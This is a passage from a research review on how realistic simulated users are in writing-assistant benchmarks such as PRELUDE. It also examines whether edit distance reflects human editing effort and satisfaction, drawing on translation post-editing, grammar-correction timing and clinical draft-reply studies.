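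Steering the model along the user direction made its requests shorter, more casual and less packed with information, while steering the opposite way produced long, structured requests. The user direction also pointed away from most of the assistant-like traits measured, such as being cooperative and accommodating. This is good evidence that the difference between the user and assistant roles exists inside the model and affects how it writes. It is unknown whether this direction also affects edits, but it could explain why a model asked to revise a summary tends to rewrite it rather than delete a sentence.

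Steering was less successful at reproducing individual users. In SimulatorArena's mathematics task, where the simulated user plays a struggling student, the strongest setting raised the share of messages with mistakes from 13% to 25%, although real students made mistakes in only 10%. Steering also weakened the effect of individual profiles. When the simulator was given a profile of the student's writing style and a target message length, its similarity score fell from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5 as steering increased. An editor steered this way might make fewer unnecessary changes but also follow its hidden profile less closely, which would undermine the benchmark.

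A simulated user that acts like an assistant can also fail to distinguish good agents from bad ones. In the human study by Suh and colleagues, participants wrote a blog post, creative piece or personal statement while comparing two assistants' responses over at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user to the one trained with a role-playing simulated user 57% of the time.

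When the role-playing user supplied the user's side of the conversation, LLM judges gave these two assistants nearly identical scores, 88.7 and 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned user, the scores were 82.5 and 72.9. This is direct evidence that an unrealistic simulated user can hide a difference that matters to people. In an automated test on real users' requests, the gap between the two assistants was among the largest for creative writing and editing. The gap was not significant for mathematics and coding, where an answer is more often simply right or wrong.

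### What makes simulated users more realistic

Researchers have tried several ways to improve simulated users. The results below come from different tests, so the sizes of the improvements can't be compared directly.

| Change to the simulated user | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed individual profile (Dou and colleagues) | Rank correlation with human ratings, document writing | 0.55 | 0.70 |
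| Profile and message length (Jeong and colleagues) | Similarity to real students, out of 5 | 2.57 | 3.50 |
| Steering towards the user's role (Jeong and colleagues) | Similarity to real students, out of 5 | 2.61 | 2.73 |
| Varied personalities and better prompts (Suh and colleagues) | Trained assistant's win rate over the original | 55% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning on real messages (Suh and colleagues) | Trained assistant's win rate over the original | 55% | 68% |
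| Prompt based on known differences from people (Zhou and colleagues) | Likeness to people, out of 100 | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Profiles produced some of the clearest gains, but they depend on information about real people. In Jeong and colleagues' mathematics test, the prompt included the length of the real student's messages. A benchmark designer who invents a user can't supply such details accurately.

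Describing human behaviour in the prompt can backfire. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to imitate the habits they observed in their participants. Some features became more like people's, but others became less so, and the overall score fell. The experiment covered only 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that better prompts could work. In PRELUDE, an instruction to "make only small edits" could similarly lead the simulated user to leave serious faults in place.

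A more capable model is not necessarily a more realistic user either. In the customer-service study, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 for likeness to people, slightly below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Suh and colleagues found that a larger model helped only when they fine-tuned it on real messages. Increasing the fine-tuned model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the original from 68% to 75%.

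Fine-tuning has a mixed record. Four models specialised for playing users or imitating people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 in the customer-service study, below the better general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the specialised models' difficulty following complex instructions. One of them introduced itself as a customer-service agent in some conversations. A simulated editor has to behave like a person and also follow instructions to apply a particular profile. Fine-tuning a large model on human edits to similar drafts might provide both abilities.

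Whatever the method, the improved simulated user would still need testing against people. For customer service, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full comparison of agents in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same. They also recommend testing the simulated user on human conversations that were not used to improve it. In an editing benchmark, people and the simulated user should receive the same drafts from several agents, so researchers can compare how often they edit and what and how much they change.

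Such a test would have to be much larger than PRELUDE's. Suppose people leave 60% of summaries alone and change an average of 53 tokens in the others, with a standard deviation also of 53. If the true difference between the CIPHER and oracle agents is as large as the one seen with the three people, a test would need about 150 summaries per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting it. CIPHER's lead over the best in-context agent was only 15% in simulation, and detecting a lead that small would take more than 2,000 summaries per agent. Using the same articles for both agents would reduce these numbers. Asking people which of two drafts they prefer would take even less work, but they may not prefer the draft they would edit less.

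## Whether edit distance tracks human effort and satisfaction

Gao and colleagues assume that a larger edit distance means more work for the user. A simulated user can't test this, because GPT-4 writes out the whole revision whether it changes one word or all of them, and it can't tell us how hard the revision was. The evidence therefore has to come from people. Much of it comes from translation, where correcting machine output was a job long before today's writing assistants.

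### Typing, time and thought

Translation researchers call the job of correcting machine translations post-editing. *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (Koponen, 2012) summarises the three kinds of effort that Hans Krings distinguished in 2001. Temporal effort is the time the editor spends. Technical effort is the typing, cutting and pasting. Cognitive effort is the work of finding what is wrong and planning how to fix it. Krings saw temporal effort as the result of the other two, and cognitive effort as the decisive one.

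Edit distance estimates only technical effort. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, give two examples of how little it can reveal about other kinds of effort. One machine translation of a product review dropped the word "not" and so recommended a product the reviewer had warned against. Fixing it takes one insertion, but only an editor who compares the translation with the original will notice the error. The other translation, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", needs at least five word edits, but any reader can see that it is wrong and guess what it means.

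### Edit counts in machine translation

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined two measures that translation researchers still use. One of them, translation edit rate (TER), is the number of edits that turn a machine translation into a reference translation, divided by the average length of the references. Inserting, deleting or substituting a single word counts as one edit, and so does moving a phrase of any length.

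In one of their examples, the machine translation has "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and it omits the word "American" later in the sentence. TER counts four edits (one move, two substitutions and one insertion). Levenshtein distance, which doesn't allow moves, counts six.

The two sentences mean almost the same thing, so most of these edits are unnecessary. Snover and colleagues therefore added human-targeted TER (HTER), in which a person edits the machine's translation until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the edited version serves as the reference. In their test on 100 Arabic sentences, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% with TER to 33.5% with HTER. HTER is the measure closest to the edit cost in writing benchmarks, since both compare a draft with an edited version of it.

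The editors worked differently from ordinary users because Snover and colleagues had coached them to make as few edits as possible. The editors took 3 to 7 minutes per sentence. Without the coaching, Snover and colleagues warn, editors would do whatever was easiest, such as copying a reference translation over the draft, and the edit rate would be much higher. Pasting in a new sentence takes seconds but counts as many edits, while the smallest repair takes minutes to find. The revision with the lowest edit distance may therefore be one of the more laborious to produce.

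Scarton and colleagues compared edit rates with the time five professional translators took to correct the same 1,047 segments, machine-translated from English to Spanish. The translators worked in a program that logged their time and keystrokes. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the segments matched their ranking by time per word, with 1 being a perfect match. Higher scores on the last two measures should go with less time, so the table omits their minus signs.

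| Measure | Individual translators | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Keys pressed per character | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.76 |
| HTER | 0.58 to 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Ratings of how well the translation kept the meaning | 0.38 to 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Word overlap with an existing translation (BLEU) | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.33 |

HTER tracked editing time much better than people's ratings of the translations did. It also came close to the keystroke count, so recording an editor's typing would have little advantage over comparing the two texts.

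One translator's editing time is also hard to predict from the others'. Each translator's time per word correlated at 0.58 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. A translator's HTER predicted the others' times nearly as well in most cases, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.62. The slowest translator took 4.23 seconds per word and the fastest 2.42, although their average edit rates were similar, at 0.30 and 0.27. No measure based on the texts alone could account for that difference, which probably comes from how the two people work.

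### Small edits that take a long time

Koponen looked for sentences where the edit rate and translators' opinions disagreed. Three professional translators had rated how much editing each English–Spanish translation would need. For 37 sentences, they expected to change at least half the text, but the actual edit rate was 33% or lower. These sentences averaged 40 tokens, compared with 19 for equally edited sentences that the translators had rated as easy. The poorly rated sentences also had more words that had to move, and moves of two or more places had the strongest link with low ratings.

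Another 35 sentences had the opposite pattern, with edit rates of at least 45% but ratings that predicted little work. They contained more changes to word forms, such as corrected verb endings. An editor can spot and fix such errors one at a time without rethinking the sentence.

Sentence length explains part of Koponen's result, even without differences in mental effort. An edit rate is a proportion, so at the same rate a 40-token sentence needs about twice as many edits as a 19-token one. Koponen suggests that long sentences also make it harder to see what needs changing. However, the ratings were estimates of the editing required and don't measure how hard the work turned out to be.

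In *Time Is Effort*, a study of grammar-correction software, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) measured how long eight professional editors took to correct 5,789 English sentences in three versions: the original and the output of two correction tools. The researchers then tried to predict the time each correction took from the number and types of edits and the length of the sentence.

The best predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual times, so they explained about a third of the variation. They were off by about 16 seconds on average, while a typical sentence took around 30 seconds. Distinguishing 24 types of edit instead of three broad categories barely improved the correlation, from 0.559 to 0.565. Paraphrasing and punctuation changes had the largest effects on time, while spelling corrections had a small one.

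According to Vadehra and colleagues, editors also spent time deciding whether a sentence was wrong at all. They spent an average of 31.2 seconds on an original sentence and about 27 on one that a tool had already corrected. Even good software saved only about an eighth of the editing time, presumably because the editors still had to read everything and compare the tool's version with the original.

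Typing and thinking can still decrease together when a draft saves a lot of work. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) compared editing a draft with translating from scratch, using pauses in typing as a sign of thought. Editing reduced total time by 63%, keystrokes by 59% and the frequency of pauses by 63%. The average pause was 12% longer, perhaps because mostly hard decisions remained.

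### Four accountants and 800 edited answers

The evidence closest to ordinary use of a writing assistant comes from Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*. They had Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from early 2024, answer 200 French-language accounting questions without access to specialist information. Four accounting experts then edited all 200 answers. Each expert received the draft and an expert-written answer, then corrected errors, updated the content and improved the text. Devatine and Abraham recorded the time from when the draft appeared until the accountant submitted the revision.

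They compared these 800 editing times with several measures of the difference between draft and revision, including a new one based on compression. They calculated each measure twice, once starting from the draft alone and once from the draft with the expert's answer attached, because the accountants could copy from that answer. The table gives each measure's correlation with editing time.

| Measure | Draft only | Draft and expert's answer |
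|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CharacTER (edit rate in characters) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Levenshtein distance did fairly well when the comparison used only the draft, accounting for about 46% of the variation in time. Compression distance was hardly better, at 50%. It has a large advantage only when the program also has the text the accountants could copy from.

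Attaching that text biases the comparison against Levenshtein distance. The accountants never had to delete the expert's answer, since it was not in their draft, but the distance includes deleting every part of it that they didn't use. The fall from 0.68 to 0.59 therefore shows that Levenshtein distance can't make use of a second source, not that ordinary edit distance is a worse guide to time than 0.68 suggests.

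Devatine and Abraham also analysed the translations collected by Scarton and colleagues. For individual translators, Levenshtein distance correlated with keystrokes at 0.82 to 0.91, but with time at only 0.55 to 0.73. It estimates typing well, and much of the time it doesn't account for was probably spent reading and thinking. Compression distance did about as well as Levenshtein distance on both measures. Devatine and Abraham attribute this similarity to the translators' editing program, which didn't directly support moving blocks of text.

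TER correlated poorly with time in this analysis (0.26 to 0.38), although HTER had done well on the same translations. The main reason is probably that the two studies used different measures of time. Scarton and colleagues compared an edit rate with time per word, while Devatine and Abraham compared one with total time, which depends heavily on a text's length. In writing benchmarks, PRELUDE's raw cost is likewise the better candidate for estimating a user's total editing time, while the normalised edit cost of Misra and colleagues is closer to time per word. Raw distance does well partly because long texts take longer to edit and offer more to change.

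The accountants were mostly correcting facts with the right answer in front of them. Someone adjusting the tone of an email has no such text to copy and may spend longer choosing words, so the correlation could be higher or lower for the style edits in PRELUDE.

### Counting a moved paragraph once

Compression distance rests on a method that file-compression programs use to avoid storing the same passage twice. The method, called LZ77, reads a text from left to right and divides it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest passage that has already occurred earlier in the text, and a symbol that has never occurred before is a phrase by itself. If *S* is the draft and *T* the revision, the distance is

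*d*(*S* → *T*) = LZ(*S* | *T*) − LZ(*S*),

where LZ counts the phrases and the vertical bar is a marker between the two texts. The result is the number of phrases needed to describe the revision for a reader who already has the draft.

If a user swaps two different 50-token paragraphs, the Levenshtein distance can be as high as 100. The LZ77 distance is 3, one for the marker and one for each paragraph copied from the draft. An unchanged draft has a distance of 2, one for the marker and one for the copy of the whole text, so the swap adds only 1, which is sensible for one cut and one paste.

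A passage pasted from the expert's answer works the same way. If *S* includes the answer, the whole passage is one phrase, however long it is. Otherwise, the program has to build it from many short pieces that happen to occur in the draft.

The measure would be risky for agents to minimize, because deletions add almost nothing to it. If the user removes the last paragraph, the remaining text is still a single copy of part of the draft, so the distance is the same as if the user had changed nothing. Cutting a passage of any length from the middle adds only one phrase. This fits the physical act of selecting text and pressing a key. But an agent could append any amount of unwanted text to a good draft without increasing the distance, even though the user would have to read that text before deciding to remove it.

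Devatine and Abraham also asked Claude to edit the answers in three ways: normally, while keeping the structure, and as quickly as possible. The compression distance tended to be smaller under the last two instructions. They interpret this as a sign that the model understands what quick editing involves. The comparison didn't measure human editing time, so it shows only that these instructions tended to make the model edit less. They could still help restrain a simulated user that rewrites too much.

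### Charging more for facts than for phrasing

Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, tried to include the thought behind an edit. They study assistants that suggest how to continue a text while the user is writing, and they measure the work of repairing an accepted suggestion with what they call knowledge-aware editing distance. A language model lists the changes that turn the suggestion into the final text and gives each one points:

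| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| Adding or changing a name, technical term, exact number or anything else that needs checking | 3 |
| Adding or changing an ordinary noun or description | 1 |
| Substantial change to the main verb or the sentence structure | 2 |
| Minor change of wording | 1 |
| Wording with the same meaning | 0 |

Deletions count only as changes of wording. The distance is the total number of points for the cheapest reasonable list of changes.

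In one example, a suggested sentence gives the temperature of an experiment as 273 K when the correct figure is 298 K. Correcting it changes two characters, so the Levenshtein distance is two. The new measure gives the correction three points because the writer has to notice the error and look up the right number.

Fang and colleagues tested knowledge-aware distance on CoAuthor, a collection of writing sessions that records how and when people revised a model's suggestions. Its correlation with editing time was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.58 for compression distance. The rank correlations were 0.79, 0.68 and 0.67. Weighting edits by their content therefore seems to help, though more than half of the variation in editing time remains unexplained. Compression distance did not have the advantage here that it had with the accountants, who had a second text to copy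 from.

The measure is also less reliable than a simple count. In the worked example in Fang and colleagues' prompt, the model is supposed to count one point for changing "protein" to "The protein", but both sentences already begin with "The protein". A different model, or the same model on another day, may list different changes. The point values are a plausible guess, but Vadehra and colleagues got only a small benefit from distinguishing types of edits, which is a reason to doubt that any fixed set of weights will suit every task.

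This measure would be less useful for writing benchmarks about style. When PRELUDE's simulated user rewrites a news summary for young children, most of the changes are to wording and sentence structure, and the names and numbers may stay the same. The measure would then count the rewrite as a small edit, even though a person might find it quite demanding.

### Work that leaves no trace in the text

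Every measure so far compares two finished texts, so it misses much of an editor's work. A user may check three figures in a draft, find them all correct, and change nothing. Another may rewrite the opening four times and then restore the original. The edit distance is zero in both cases. Keystroke records would show the second user's work but not the first's.

Accounting for reading time alone can reverse a comparison of two agents by edit cost. Suppose a user reads four words per second and needs two seconds for each edit. A 100-word draft with 20 edits takes 65 seconds, 25 for reading and 40 for editing. A 300-word draft with ten edits takes 95 seconds. The agent that wrote the longer draft has half the edit cost but takes almost 50% more of the user's time.

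Hospitals have tested this trade-off on a large scale. Several now use language models to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals, and the software records how long clinicians spend on each one. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compares clinicians who started with a blank reply with those who started from a draft and kept at least 10% of it. The table gives median times in seconds, so the parts don't add up to the total.

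| | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Draft, at least 10% kept | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft, less than 10% kept | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who used a draft spent 14 seconds less writing, but 19 seconds more before they started, when they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. The difference in total time was not statistically significant. An edit-distance cost would capture some of the change in writing time but none of the extra reading time. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they answered from scratch may have been simpler.

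*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* followed physicians before and after the drafts became available, which partly avoids this problem. Across 10,679 replies, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds for physicians who received drafts immediately, and from 21 to 23 seconds for a control group without drafts. The first group's median time for writing a reply fell from 70 to 60 seconds in the next period, then rose to 65 in the last. The comparison is not exact because the groups' reading times differed from the start, but physicians with drafts again spent more time reading and slightly less time writing.

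*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, from 2023 to 2025, of replies drafted for clinicians. In real use, clinicians adopted few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used. The drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. They did not consistently save time, but many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden. Editing may have been less tiring than starting from an empty page, even when it took just as long. If so, time, like edit distance, is an incomplete measure of effort.

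It is harder for an assistant to save effort on these replies to patients than on translation. A translator without a draft has to type every sentence, so even a mediocre draft can save a lot of typing. A reply to a patient may take little more than a minute to write, so a draft saves less time, and the clinician who signs it has to be sure every statement is right.

Fang and colleagues also found higher acceptance without shorter editing time in a test with 30 people. When their assistant adapted the timing and style of its suggestions to the stage of writing, users accepted 27.9% of them, compared with 21.6% for a version that used only past interactions. Average editing time was about 31 minutes with both versions. Acceptance may have risen partly because the adaptive version waited longer before interrupting people at the stage when they were most likely to refuse.

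### Ratings and edits

A user's satisfaction with a draft is different from the work of editing it. A translation that omits "not" takes one edit to fix if the editor notices, but would badly mislead a reader if the editor did not. An email with the wrong tone throughout might need a hundred edits, yet cause no harm if sent as it is.

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou asked people to rate each summary from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the assigned audience, and then to edit it. The correlation between a summary's rating and its normalised edit distance was −0.32. People tended to edit summaries more heavily when they rated them lower, but ratings account for only about 10% of the variation in edit distance. The calculation compares each person's summaries with one another, so differences in how generously people rate don't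 explain the weak correlation.

BERTScore, which compares meaning, did little better at 0.37. Much of the mismatch probably comes from how much people chose to edit after rating a draft. One person may give a summary 40 points but delete only two sentences because fixing the rest would take too long, while another may give it 80 and then polish every line. Gröner and Chiou treat the result as a side observation.

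The ratings also concern the draft and its suitability for an imaginary audience. They don't measure whether people were satisfied with the revision or felt the assistant had saved them work. A user who works hard on a promising draft could end up happier than one who sends a dull draft after a single change.

Edit distance and people's ratings agree better on averages than on individual summaries. People rated the drafts for children about 22 points lower than those for managers and also changed the drafts for children more, so the two measures agree on a larger difference like this one.

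Research on translation gives stronger support for edit distance. Snover and colleagues found that HTER, an edit-distance measure based on human corrections, agreed with people's judgements of translation quality at least as well as those judgements agreed with each other. Their editors tried to make as few changes as possible, which removes most of the variation between people who polish and people who don't. The result therefore supports edit distance measured from minimal edits, which ordinary users don't necessarily make.

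Edit distance tracks human rankings of grammar tools less consistently. Vadehra and colleagues compared rankings based on human judgement with the number of edits each tool's output still needed. For six tools tested on two sets of texts, fewer remaining edits went almost perfectly with a better ranking (correlations of −0.96 and −0.93). For two other groups of 12 and 15 tools, the correlations were slightly positive (0.28 and 0.18), so if anything people preferred tools whose output needed more edits. In the larger group, people ranked the corrections by GPT-3.5 and by human editors highest, and these made two to three times as many changes as the others. The study counted edits against corrections written in advance, so a bold rewrite scored worse even if it was good. Counting edits against a corrected version of each tool's own output might have given a different result.

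### What an unedited draft may mean

An unedited draft has an edit cost of zero, the best possible result. PRELUDE's simulated user leaves a draft unedited only after answering that it fits. A person may do so because they approve of the draft, but they may also not care because the email is unimportant, be tired of editing, or defer to the software on how such a text should sound.

Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged. They acknowledge that an unchanged summary could mean either a good draft or a lack of effort.

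The ratings weakly suggest that the 16 people approved of the drafts they left unedited. With these people included, the correlation between ratings and BERTScore was 0.49 instead of 0.37. Adding many unedited drafts with random ratings should have weakened the correlation, so these people probably rated their unedited drafts fairly high. However, someone who doesn't want to edit also has a reason to say that a draft is fine. The two correlations also aren't strictly comparable, because the reported degrees of freedom suggest that one of them pools all 460 summaries instead of comparing each person's summaries with one another.

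Deference is harder to detect because the user may sincerely believe the draft is good. Krings found that translators considered fewer alternative wordings when correcting a machine translation than when translating from scratch. A user who sees a competent email may never think of the shorter, friendlier one they would have written. They would say they were satisfied, and in one sense they would be, but the lack of edits wouldn't show that the agent had learned their preferences.

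The reason a user accepts a draft matters most for agents that learn. If a tired user accepts a poor draft, CIPHER keeps the preference description that produced it, and SFT trains the model to imitate the draft. DPO ignores accepted drafts, so it learns nothing from real approvals but also avoids training on false ones.

Edits are similarly ambiguous because people also change texts that have nothing wrong with them. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), post-editors received professional human translations mixed in with machine translations. The human translations had an average similarity of 0.90 to their edited versions, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.75 for the machine translations.

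Researchers could separate some of these cases with little extra work. They could record how long each user takes to accept a draft, which shows whether the user had time to read it. They could also put an obvious mistake in a few drafts, such as the wrong day for a meeting, to see whether users read them. Asking for a rating after some of the unedited drafts would help distinguish approval from indifference, as long as it happened rarely enough not to become another chore. To detect deference, which all of these checks would miss, researchers would need some users to write their own version before seeing the draft.

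### The case for edit distance

Edit distance takes very little computation, and two researchers with the same texts and tokenizer will always get the same number. An LLM judge, by contrast, can score the same texts differently from one run to the next or after an update. Recorded time requires people who work without interruptions, and even then the times vary a great deal between people.

Larger edit distances also went with longer times in every set of timed edits described here, usually with a correlation between about 0.55 and 0.75. A benchmark needs to compare averages over many drafts, so it doesn't have to predict how long each edit will take, and averaging shrinks chance errors. If the time for a single draft differs from what its edit distance suggests by 30 seconds in either direction, the average over 200 drafts will be off by only about two seconds, as long as the errors are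 unrelated.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same agent. If one agent's drafts are longer, or full of claims the user has to verify, each may take the user 20 seconds more than its edit cost implies, and the average over 200 drafts will still be off by 20 seconds. Edit distance is therefore safest for comparing agents whose drafts are similar in length and content and differ mainly in how well they fit the user's style. The agents in PRELUDE partly meet this condition because they use the same model and documents, but their drafts differ in length.

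A large difference in edit cost is more trustworthy than a small one. The best CIPHER variant reduced the edit cost of PRELUDE's emails by 73%, and extra reading is unlikely to cancel a saving that large if real users edited in the same way. A 10% difference between two learning agents could easily disappear once somebody measured the time users spent. Publishing draft lengths beside edit costs would let readers estimate the reading time, and timing even a few people on drafts from each agent would show whether drafts with lower edit costs also take less time to finish.
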